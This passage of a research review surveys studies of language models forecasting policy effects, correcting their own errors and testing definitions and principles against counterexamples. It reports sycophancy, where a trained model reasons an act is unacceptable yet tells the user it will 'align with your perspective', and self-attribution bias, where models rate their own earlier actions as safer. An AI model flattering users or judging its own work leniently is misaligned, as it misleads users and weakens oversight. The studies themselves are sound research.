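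Some of PPCR-IM's lead over GPT 5.1 may come from flagging indicators more freely, because a graph with dozens of effects gives a model more reasons to call an indicator affected. PPCR-IM didn't flag everything, or it would have found more than 60%. The share of flagged indicators that the experts also considered relevant would show whether freer flagging contributed, and it can be calculated from the existing lists. The three scores also ignore direction, so a system that expects unemployment to fall gets full credit when it rises. Song and Li acknowledge that some of the generated consequences are generic or weakly justified.

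National indicators are also rather coarse. Flagging "trade" for the tariff formula would have been correct and would not have led anyone to Lesotho.

### Models against people on the same questions

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, November 2026) tests people and models on equal terms. It concerns Weibo, a Chinese social network whose users can attach corrections to misleading posts. Weibo changed the rules for these corrections five times between November 2023 and October 2025. In May 2025, for instance, it began paying 5 to 50 yuan for eligible corrections that it approved.

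For each change, forecasters had to predict whether four measures would increase, stay stable or decrease: how many corrections users submitted, how many people contributed, how many corrections Weibo displayed, and how much attention each correction got on average. They made separate predictions for the first two weeks and for days 29 to 90, answering 40 questions in total. To set the correct answers, the researchers projected earlier activity forward with a statistical model and counted anything within 20% of the projection as stable.

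After the payments began, submissions, contributors and displayed corrections all rose. Average attention held steady for two weeks and later fell. The payments may not have caused the fall, but Weibo would have liked to know about this possible side effect in advance.

Twelve people familiar with the system got the same material as four models, namely the text of each policy and up to 90 days of earlier activity. These are the percentages of correct answers:

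| Forecaster | Days 1–14 | Days 29–90 | All 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| People (average of 12) | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Always answering "increase" | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53% | 25% | 39% |

GPT-6 Astra clearly did best, and the people did about as well as the next two models. It led them by roughly seven questions out of 40, but the questions are not independent because they all concern five changes on one website. All five changes also happened before April 2026, which Vivalt gives as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. Its training data is unlikely to have included daily counts of Weibo corrections, but it could have included reports of how the payments worked out.

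The answers measure what followed each change, which may partly reflect other things happening on Weibo at the time. Even so, the test is closer than most to an adviser's work, because the changes were ordinary management decisions with messy outcomes.

### Simulated populations

Researchers can also ask a model to play the people a policy affects and add up what they do, instead of asking it for the answer directly. In a version of this, Fan and colleagues had each model propose settings for a simulation of Weibo's contributors, adjusted the settings to fit the first days after each change, and used the simulation to forecast each remaining day. The forecasts barely followed the real ups and downs, with average correlations from −0.10 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. GPT-6 Astra's simulation also did poorly, although the model had answered well about overall direction.

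Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, simulated how residents of the United Arab Emirates responded to COVID-19 restrictions. A small Gemini model played ten invented residents, and the researchers scaled its answers to fit phone data on how much time people spent in six kinds of places. On later dates, the simulation's average error was 20.7% lower than that of a standard statistical method. But the simulation did worse in three of the six categories, and without workplaces, where its error was 8 and the statistical method's was 70, its average error would have been 18% higher than the statistical method's. The test also covered only ten dates.

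A simulation that predicts poorly can still be a good way to think of cases. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates a university graduation ceremony with 12,278 guests, for planning what to do in a fire, a storm or a shooting. Planners can move staff, block an exit or reword an announcement, see how the crowd reacts, and ask a simulated guest why they ran a particular way. Five emergency planners who tried it found weaknesses in their plans that they hadn't recognised before, often because the crowd did something they had assumed it would not.

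The researchers present the system as a tool for exploring possibilities rather than predicting them. That may be enough for finding counterexamples. If simulated guests misread an announcement, the planners can reread it and decide whether real guests might do the same, without knowing how often it would happen. However, nobody counted how many of the weaknesses were real, and the study has no comparison group that reviewed the same plans without the simulation.

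### The step from prediction to advice

Most of these tests named the outcome, so they measure whether a model knows the answer to a question that a real user might never think to ask. A daycare manager who wants to set a late fee, for example, probably won't ask whether it could make parents later. PPCR-IM and the evacuation simulation come closer to testing whether a model finds such effects without being asked, but neither study counted false alarms.

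The policies also came from governments, companies and experimenters. No model had to propose a policy such as the Haifa late fee, predict its effect, and then withdraw or change the proposal. No one trained a language model to make these predictions better, either. Collections like EconCausal could supply the scores for such training, as simulated events have in other work, but rewarding a model for correctly answering "increase" or "decrease" would not train it to raise a problem unprompted.

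## Finding an error in one's own answer and in someone else's

In the policy tests, a researcher chose what the model should think about. A model that checks its own recommendation has to start the check itself, on text it has just written. Most research on whether models can do this uses mathematics and code, where the researcher knows the error and can see whether the model found it.

### Early hopes and doubts

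In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries, including their own, and the critiques helped people find flaws they had missed. The models were better at telling a flawed answer from a sound one than at describing the flaw, which suggested that they could detect flaws that their critiques left out. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites newer, similar evidence. Internal signals of confidence affect whether a model declines to answer, but the confidence it expresses in words does not guide that decision, even when penalties for errors make declining the best choice.

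In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that asking models to review their own answers often made their reasoning worse when they got no outside information about whether the answers were right. Models that knew of their faults should have been able to fix them. Some earlier successes at self-correction had relied on outside information. For instance, if a script asks for a second attempt only after a wrong answer, the model can't replace a right answer with a wrong one.

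The 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. The survey concluded that the difficulty lay mostly in finding the error, not in fixing it. Similarly, a 2024 study led by Gladys Tyen found that models that were bad at finding a mistake in a chain of reasoning could usually correct it once they were shown where it was.

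### The same error in two places

A model that doesn't correct an error may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to recognise it but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the error is at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. In the other, it is in the user's message. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

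In Tsui's simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. When the 3 was in the user's message, the model explained at some length that the answer is 2, but when the 3 was in its own reply, it stopped as if it had finished.

Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it like this:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's answer ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

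Success means reaching the right final answer. On one set of word problems, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 65.2% of cases when the error was the user's and in 1.9% when it was the model's own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 1.9 ÷ 65.2, or 97%. (If a model never corrects the user's errors either, the formula would divide by zero, and Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.)

There were three test sets:

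- 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer.
- 1,313 school word problems, where GPT-4.1 had put a mistake into one step of the solution and carried it through to a wrong answer.
- 448 harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that language models had really made.

Tsui ran them on 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning phase. These are the average success rates:

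| Test set | Error in user's message | Error in model's answer | Error in model's answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected nearly all the errors in its own answers, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off corrected almost none. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had an average blind spot of 41.4%.

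The last column shows what happened when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the wrong text and let the model continue. "Wait" contains no information about what the error is or whether there is one, but adding it cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. The models were evidently able to correct these errors but weren't doing so.

However, every case in the three test sets contains an error, so it is always right for the model to reconsider. The results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

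The planted errors may also be easier to correct than a model's own errors, since a model often makes a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it. Tsui checked this with errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to correct the rest wherever the errors appeared. These rates are probably a better guide than the 64.5% for a user deciding whether to trust a model's review of its own work.

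### Do models lack examples of self-correction?

Tsui attributes the blind spot to how rarely the models' training text contains self-corrections. People who write example answers for training submit the finished version, and raters prefer polished answers. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in collections of training text. In five ordinary collections, the median example had none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. The count exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the reasoning examples are much longer and "However" often doesn't signal a correction.

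A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of the reasoning examples, over 98% of them not about mathematics, and its blind spot on the three test sets fell by 76%. On the word problems, its success rate with errors in its own answers rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its success rate with users' errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall also shrinks the blind spot as the formula defines it, but most of the reduction came from the model handling its own errors better.

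Models trained by reinforcement learning fit the explanation only partly. The reasoning models that Tsui tested had small blind spots, and sometimes negative ones. But reinforcement learning can encourage a model to go back over a step without being shown examples, if doing so leads to more right answers. Blind spots can also shrink without reinforcement learning. Two Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning examples had blind spots 84% smaller than the ordinary versions.

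A model also may not have to write "Wait" to recover. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models. On word problems, three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 corrected the mistake in their reasoning less than 6% of the time, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right answer after their reasoning had ended in a wrong conclusion. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the original question, so the models weren't just solving the problem again from scratch. Tsui's scoring is based on the final answer, so it would count these silent recoveries as corrections.

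Again the models did much worse with their own mistakes. Judging by Phan and colleagues' figures, when the reasoning on the unaltered word problems was wrong, the final answer was right only 5% to 11% of the time.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation instead. A model represents its text so far as a long list of numbers, and a small change at one point affects the numbers that follow. A quantity ρ describes whether such a change grows or fades. They argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, so that the effect of an error never fades, and that a word like "Wait" restores self-correction if the size of its effect, κ, is large enough:

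κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

This argument is inconsistent. The paper estimates ρ at 1.31 for Llama 3 8B, which makes the threshold negative, so any word should work. It calls the threshold "vacuous" in this range. To explain why "Wait" works, it switches to a ρ of 0.95, where the threshold is about 0.03 and "Wait", at 0.24, is well above it. But at 0.95 the theory predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to correct. The proof also derives that κ must be *below* the threshold and then concludes that it must be above it.

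They also claim that only reinforcement learning can teach self-correction, but Tsui's 5,306 examples contradict this. One of the models they classify as trained by reinforcement learning belongs to the DeepSeek family that learned from fine-tuning on examples. Tsui's explanation is incomplete but much better supported.

### Reviewing an answer in a fresh session

If models find errors more easily in other people's text, a simple remedy is to copy the answer into a new conversation and ask for a review there. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks), and five errors were planted in each. Claude then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews in all. A program matched the findings to the planted errors.

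| Review | Findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The second review in the same session helps separate the effect of a new context from the effect of another attempt. Another attempt alone didn't help, and scored lower than a single review. The fresh session clearly beat that second review (a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000). But it scored only 1.5 points higher than a single review in the same session, well within the range of chance, and the single review found slightly more of the planted errors. The results therefore don't establish a gain over asking once. They support only the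 narrower claim that anyone who wants a second review should probably get it in a new session.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the context, because the fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request. A new session that included the request scored no better than the old session. The fresh reviews were often in English, but the program compared them with a Korean list of errors, so it may have missed some matches.

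Song's first version reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but Song later found that this ranking held in only one of the three runs. In one batch of single reviews, 92% of the findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been Claude's unedited output. Song excluded that batch and published the correction. With the batch included, all three advantages would still have looked statistically significant.

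The most likely reason the blind spot didn't show up here is that Song asked every reviewer to look for errors. In Tsui's test, nobody asks, and the model has to interrupt itself. A request for a review may have the same effect as "Wait", but it doesn't always. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models directly to rate computer code and other actions. The models still tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation.

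Using a different model may help more than using a new session. In a follow-up experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that one fresh review by Claude plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 64. Both reviewers in the mixed pair missed the other 65 errors. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer.

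### Second looks in 2026

The 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to revise their answers without outside help. One task was to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula was true, which is hard to do but easy to check. Revising removed about two thirds of the errors on average and made right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of cases.

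On tasks whose answers were harder to check, the gains were smaller and the damage greater. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In a word game with no single correct move, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) shows how much false alarms matter. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then saw each problem and the end of the solution, and either accepted it or sent it back with a critique for one revision. As reviewer, the same model rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers, but also 18 of the 52 right ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b rejected 27 wrong answers and one right one.

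Accuracy rose from 52% to 58% with self-review, which could be chance, and to 64% with review by the other model. Self-review did little harm mainly because Gemini left unchanged 15 of the 18 right answers it had rejected. The three it changed all became wrong.

Nearly half of the answers in this experiment were faulty. If only 10 in 100 were, as in the table of warnings at the start, the same rates would make about one in five of the self-review warnings right, against three in four for the other model. (About 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so its catch rate and its false-alarm rate are both probably a bit low.)

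Finding an error isn't always the hardest part of correcting it. Gemini repaired only 9 of the 41 wrong answers it had rejected. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) attributes most failures in four small open models to not noticing errors, but those models still solved fewer than 40% of problems after being shown where the error was. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make fewer errors but that the remaining ones are harder for them to correct. In its comparison, the weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the strongest.

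Training can improve a model's ability to check its own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. Developers can also reward a model for reporting its own faults.

### An absurd consequence isn't in the text

A reader can see the error in "3 + 4 = 6" from the line itself, whereas the problem with the tariff formula, "imports minus exports, divided by imports", appears only when somebody works out the rate for Lesotho. A model could reread the formula in any number of fresh sessions and find nothing wrong with it. The word "Wait" might make the model check the algebra again, but the algebra was already correct.

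Reviewers in a fresh session found 48% of the factual errors Song planted, but only 19% of the omissions and 13% of the errors that depended on where someone would use the text. There were just 30 errors of each kind, and none was an absurd consequence in the full sense, but the reviewers did worst when they had to think about something that wasn't on the page.

It also matters whether a model can confirm what it finds. Stav and colleagues had two models rate how easy the answers to various reasoning tasks were to verify, and taking a second look at an answer helped more on tasks with higher ratings. On tasks that rated low for both verification and reasoning, such as recommending a film, it helped little or made results worse. Deciding whether a bonus is unacceptable is more like recommending a film than checking a logical formula.

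Whether a text is the model's own or someone else's could matter again once the case is written down. Suppose a model calculates the bonus for every branch and writes $37,450,000 beside the one that opened in December. The absurd result is now in its own answer, and Tsui's models tended to continue past errors in their own answers without correcting them, much as ChatGPT did with its 97% for Cambodia. It may therefore help to have one model work out the cases and another, in a fresh session, judge the results. This is a guess based on experiments with arithmetic and code, and the judge would also raise some false alarms.

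A direct test would put the same flawed rule, with no worked cases, in the model's own answer in some trials and in the user's message in others. Researchers could then count how many real absurd consequences the model found in each version, and how many false alarms it raised on sound rules. If models missed Lesotho equally often in both versions, the difficulty would be thinking of the case at all, and a fresh session would not help with that.

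## Testing definitions and principles against cases

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back what one owes. Socrates answers with the case of a friend who lends you a weapon while sane, then goes mad and asks for it back. Returning it would pay the debt but hardly be just. As with the tariff formula, the fault shows up only once somebody thinks of a case where the definition fails.

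Philosophy students play an informal game in which one proposes a definition, another challenges it with a case, and the first tries to repair it. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play this game in *The Counterexample Game*. The game covers the first two steps of a consequence check, finding a case and recognising a bad result.

### An unhappy poker player

The study used 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, including friend, neighbour, to lie and to forgive. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for a friend. One copy of a model then had to describe a realistic case that the definition would misclassify. A second copy revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. The second copy's instructions prohibited switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions.

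The starting definition of "game" was "an activity done for fun". The counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Poker is still a game for this player, so the definition was too narrow. All five human raters accepted the counterexample.

After the definition of "game" was revised, the next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which is an objection only if the definition requires rules. Four of the five raters rejected it because they didn't think make-believe without rules is a game. The fifth found it plausible to call it one. Claude Opus 4.5, serving as a judge, accepted the counterexample and cited psychologists and game theorists in support. In the experiment, definitions were revised after every counterexample, including invalid ones.

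The raters were the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students. They judged 60 counterexamples from chains in which Opus 4.5 had played both roles, and accepted 32% on average. Opus itself, as judge, accepted 60%. Each of the five raters' verdicts on the 60 cases can be set against Opus's verdict on the same case, which makes 300 comparisons:

| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
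|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

A human agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. A judge like this could help filter out bad counterexamples, but its approval is weak evidence that a counterexample is good.

### Longer definitions

Opus also judged all 1,200 counterexamples from its own ten-round chains. It accepted 69% of the cases from round one, 42–50% of those from rounds two and three, and 17–30% of those from rounds six to ten. Since the human raters accepted about half as many as Opus did, the real figures are probably lower.

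A falling rate can mean that the repairs are working and leaving fewer faults to find. A perfect definition would have no valid counterexamples, but the models had to produce a counterexample in every round, so a model given a good definition could only offer a bad objection.

The definitions themselves are more worrying. Drucker and Mahowald also ran chains of 50 rounds in which GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose modestly for two rounds and then stopped rising, while its rating for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The later definitions read more and more like lists of special cases, which the instructions were meant to prevent.

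Some definitions kept returning to earlier versions. In the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know a lot, appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds. Forgetting earlier rounds can't be the whole explanation, because showing Opus the full history of the chain barely changed the share of its counterexamples that were valid (35% with the history, 36% without).

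A bonus scheme could also become too complicated if a critic has to object every time. It would gain a clause for new branches, then one for branches that moved, then one for branches that closed for repairs, until the owner could no longer tell what the scheme rewards. Letting the critic report that no good counterexample remains would clearly help, though a model would also have to learn when to do so.

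### What the game can't settle

The human raters often disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the cases, and their agreement was 0.10 to 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one definition of "to accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample, one thought the mother was making an accusation and the definition covered it, and one found the definition ambiguous. Opus's agreement with the majority of the raters was 0.42, no worse than the raters' agreement with each other. Opus mostly agreed with people about which cases were better, but was more willing to accept them.

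No human philosophers played the game under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether their definitions would have kept improving for 50 rounds. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were prompted to play without any training for the game, so the results are weak evidence of what a newer model could learn to do.

Some concepts may have no exact definition. Wittgenstein argued that games have no feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family, while the philosopher Bernard Suits defended a definition of them. If Wittgenstein was right, the chain for "game" could run forever. The share of valid counterexamples in the Opus chains ranged from 12% for "mistake" to 55% for "neighbour", and separate chains for the same concept gave similar results, so the difficulty depends partly on the concept. A bonus rule is easier in this respect because it doesn't have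 to match what a word already means, and the owner can decide where to draw the line.

It is hard to reward a model for finding good counterexamples without an agreed way to tell them from bad ones, although a machine can often check counterexamples to mathematical claims and computer programs. Another approach trains a model to make its general statements agree with its verdicts on particular cases, which avoids having to judge the cases themselves. Models' answers are often inconsistent. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small open models to apply one ethical theory to several versions of the same scenario. They translated the answers into formal logic, compared them in pairs, and found contradictions in up to 78% of the comparisons.

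### Training a model on what its statements imply

An early method of this kind comes from Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. A model may have learned that Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence and still be unable to name Karen Lawrence's child. The method tries to fill such gaps with the model's own reasoning, in three steps:

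1. The model takes a starting statement, which it may have written itself, and writes further statements that the first one implies or contradicts.
2. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, taken by itself. The procedure then looks for the most probable way of labelling them all true or false without a contradiction.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking tasks, they also train it to call the others false.

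The second step gives each set of labels a score:

score = c × p(label 1) × p(label 2) × … × p(label n)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each label, and c is 1 if the labels are consistent and 0 if they aren't. If the starting statement is true, everything it implies must be true and everything it contradicts must be false. If it is false, the other statements can each be true or false. With one starting statement, one implication and one contradiction, five of the eight possible sets of labels are consistent.

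The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Its accuracy at telling true claims from false ones rose from 71.7% to 83.5%, without any human labels. When they skipped the second step and trained the model on everything it had generated, accuracy was 77.5%, slightly worse than the 80% from training only on its own starting statements. Results varied by several points between runs, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that generating consequences helps little unless the bad ones are then removed.

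The method also helped the model use new information. After training on ten new facts, the model had to answer questions that combined them with what it already knew. It got 0.7% right with ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% with the best version of the new method. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. On questions like the one about Karen Lawrence's child, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 48.3%.

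The new facts were deliberately false, so that the model could not have known them already, and they had some odd consequences. One was that Chauncey Billups, an American basketball player, was associated with pesäpallo, a Finnish form of baseball. The model reasoned that pesäpallo is popular in Finland and concluded that Billups was born there, which doesn't strictly follow even from the false premise. In a hand-checked sample from this test, only about a third of the generated implications were strictly logical, though most were plausible.

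Another test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. For example, one pair said that the actress Zendaya was raised in the United States and that she was raised in Scotland. The table below shows the percentage of pairs that got each combination of labels. The first two rows come from the paper, and the other two can be calculated from its accuracy figures.

| Labels given to the pair | Before training | Full method | Contradictions only |
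|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 36.8% | 49.6% | 47.6% |
| Both "true" | 34.4% | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| Both "false" | 18.4% | 27.6% | 36.8% |
| Both wrong | 10.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The model labelled more pairs correctly and accepted both claims much less often. The researchers count the second result as a gain in coherence, but part of that gain came from rejecting both claims. The version trained only on generated contradictions accepted both claims least often, but it labelled slightly fewer pairs correctly than the full method and called both claims false twice as often as the untrained model. A model that called every claim false would never accept two contradictory claims, and it would label half the claims correctly.

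### Reasons that predict other answers

A model's stated reason for an answer often implies something about other cases. If it rejects a parent's excuse because camping doesn't require swimming, the same reason should apply to a child who can't swim. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to give reasons that are consistent with their answers in other cases.

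The model writes out its reasoning and answer to a question, and also answers an altered version of the question. A second model, called the simulator, reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts how the first model answered the altered version. The reasoning becomes a good example for training if the prediction is right and a bad example if it is wrong. After a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the first model tries up to ten times to rewrite the reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. This process repeats for up to six rounds.

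In one set of experiments, the original question contained a cue, such as the user's opinion or a note marking one option as correct, and the altered version left it out. In one question, a woman had eaten the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning. She asked whether it was really that big a deal and added that she thought the answer was no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no, but it answered yes when the question omitted her opinion. Before training, its reasoning mentioned her view but presented the answer as its own judgement that the act was minor. After training, it still answered no, but it first reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and would typically count as unacceptable, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

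The researchers' score combined the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator caught with the share of other answers that it correctly left alone. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions, and by about 35 on a general-knowledge test. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 87% of the cue-driven answers after training, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Training improved the score much more than prompting did. For Qwen3-235B, describing the test in the prompt raised the score by about 11 points, compared with about 36 for training.

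The gains nearly vanished when a language model altered each question in more varied ways, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about something else. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and it didn't rise on the general-knowledge test. On two of the four other sets, the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning.

In one of the successes, a parent had stopped taking a son camping "because he knows how to swim", and the model judged that this reason made no sense. In the altered version the son could not swim, and the model rejected that reason too. Given the model's original reasoning, the simulator had wrongly predicted that the model would accept the second reason. After training, the model also explained that a child doesn't need to be able to swim to go to a camp, and the simulator predicted the answer correctly.

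The new reasoning is more useful because it shows what the model would conclude in the other case. But that conclusion is questionable, since many parents would hesitate to camp by a lake with a child who can't swim. The training counts the reasoning as a success because it predicts the model's answer, whether or not it is sensible.

Another experiment may explain why cues worked so much better than varied alterations. Hase and Potts moved the cue into the altered question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it, without knowing which cue would appear. If it discussed a note marking the correct answer but the altered question quoted a professor, its reasoning didn't help the simulator. Likewise, a model explaining a tariff formula would have to think of Lesotho before it could describe the formula's effect there.

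### When a principle and a verdict disagree

Suppose that a model does think of the right case, and that its principle and its judgement of the case conflict. Say it gives a 90% probability to the principle that people should return what they borrowed when the owner asks. Asked directly about the mad friend, it gives only 20% to the verdict that you should return the weapon. If the principle is true without exception, the verdict must be true as well. The second step of Deductive Closure Training compares these possibilities:

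| Principle | "Return the weapon" | Consistent? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| True | False | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| False | True | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| False | False | Yes | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

The model rates the principle true and the verdict false, and the method excludes only that combination. Of the remaining combinations, the most probable is that both are true. The method would therefore make the model consistent by training it to accept the absurd consequence, that one should hand a weapon to a madman.

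If the model gave the verdict a probability of only 5%, the principle would lose, because accepting both would score 0.045 and rejecting both would score 0.095. In general, the principle survives if the model is more confident that the principle is true than that the verdict is false. This is a reasonable way to settle a conflict when the model's confidence is reliable. But when a recommendation sounds good and has an absurd consequence, the model is likely to be too confident in the general rule.

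A model may keep the principle if it thinks of one bad case but give it up if it thinks of two. Suppose it also considers a drunk friend who wants his car keys back, and again gives a 20% probability that returning them is right. Accepting the principle and both verdicts now scores 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, while rejecting all three scores 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, so the model rejects the principle. Ordinary cases, such as returning a library book, don't change this result, because their verdicts can be true whether or not the principle holds without exception.

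Developers can also decide in advance whether the principle or the judgment about a case takes priority. When the starting statement comes from a trusted source, Akyürek and colleagues fix it as true and discard whatever conflicts with it. If that statement is the borrowing principle, the model would always recommend returning the friend's weapon. Counterfactual Simulation Training does nearly the opposite, since it is meant to keep the model's answers stable and change the stated reasons to fit them. A model that would refuse to return the weapon might learn to state the exception openly. But if the model would return the weapon, the training would teach it to give reasons that predict this answer, without correcting it.

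In the method philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person revises both general principles and particular judgements until they agree. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) traces the idea to Nelson Goodman, who applied it to logic, and John Rawls, who made it popular in ethics. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes applying a later version to language models. This version also uses background theories, which should rest on evidence largely independent of the principles and judgements in question. In Socrates' case, what people know about madness and weapons suggests that someone may get hurt. That gives them a reason, separate from the principle and the verdict themselves, to keep the verdict and change the principle.

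Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, discuss reflective equilibrium as a possible end state of training a model for coherence. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% choose each of four other combinations. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, even though mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup is more popular on fries. They also prove a lower limit on the accuracy this training can reach when it has some correct answers to learn from. The limit is higher when the original model's probabilities are closer to the truth. Training for coherence can therefore help a model that is mostly right about a subject, but the proof gives no such assurance for a model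 that starts out badly wrong.

### Consistent and still wrong

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which consistency did not guarantee good judgement. The researchers took 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, and a logic program confirmed that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small Gemma model then wrote competing arguments about each dilemma and judged them in pairs, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred.

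After training, the model's verdicts were more stable. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a questionable framing from the user in 7.5% of advice posts, up from 5.2%. It also still sided with whoever was telling the story, even when the other party to the dispute told it, in 44% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Someone who tested only the stability of its verdicts would have concluded that its moral judgement had improved.

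The study trained one small model and rewarded it for good arguments, with consistency as a by-product. The fall in accuracy was also modest. The logic program could confirm that two duties conflict, but the researchers' encoding of the dilemmas could not express that one duty outweighs the other, so preventing a murder and returning a weapon would look equally binding.

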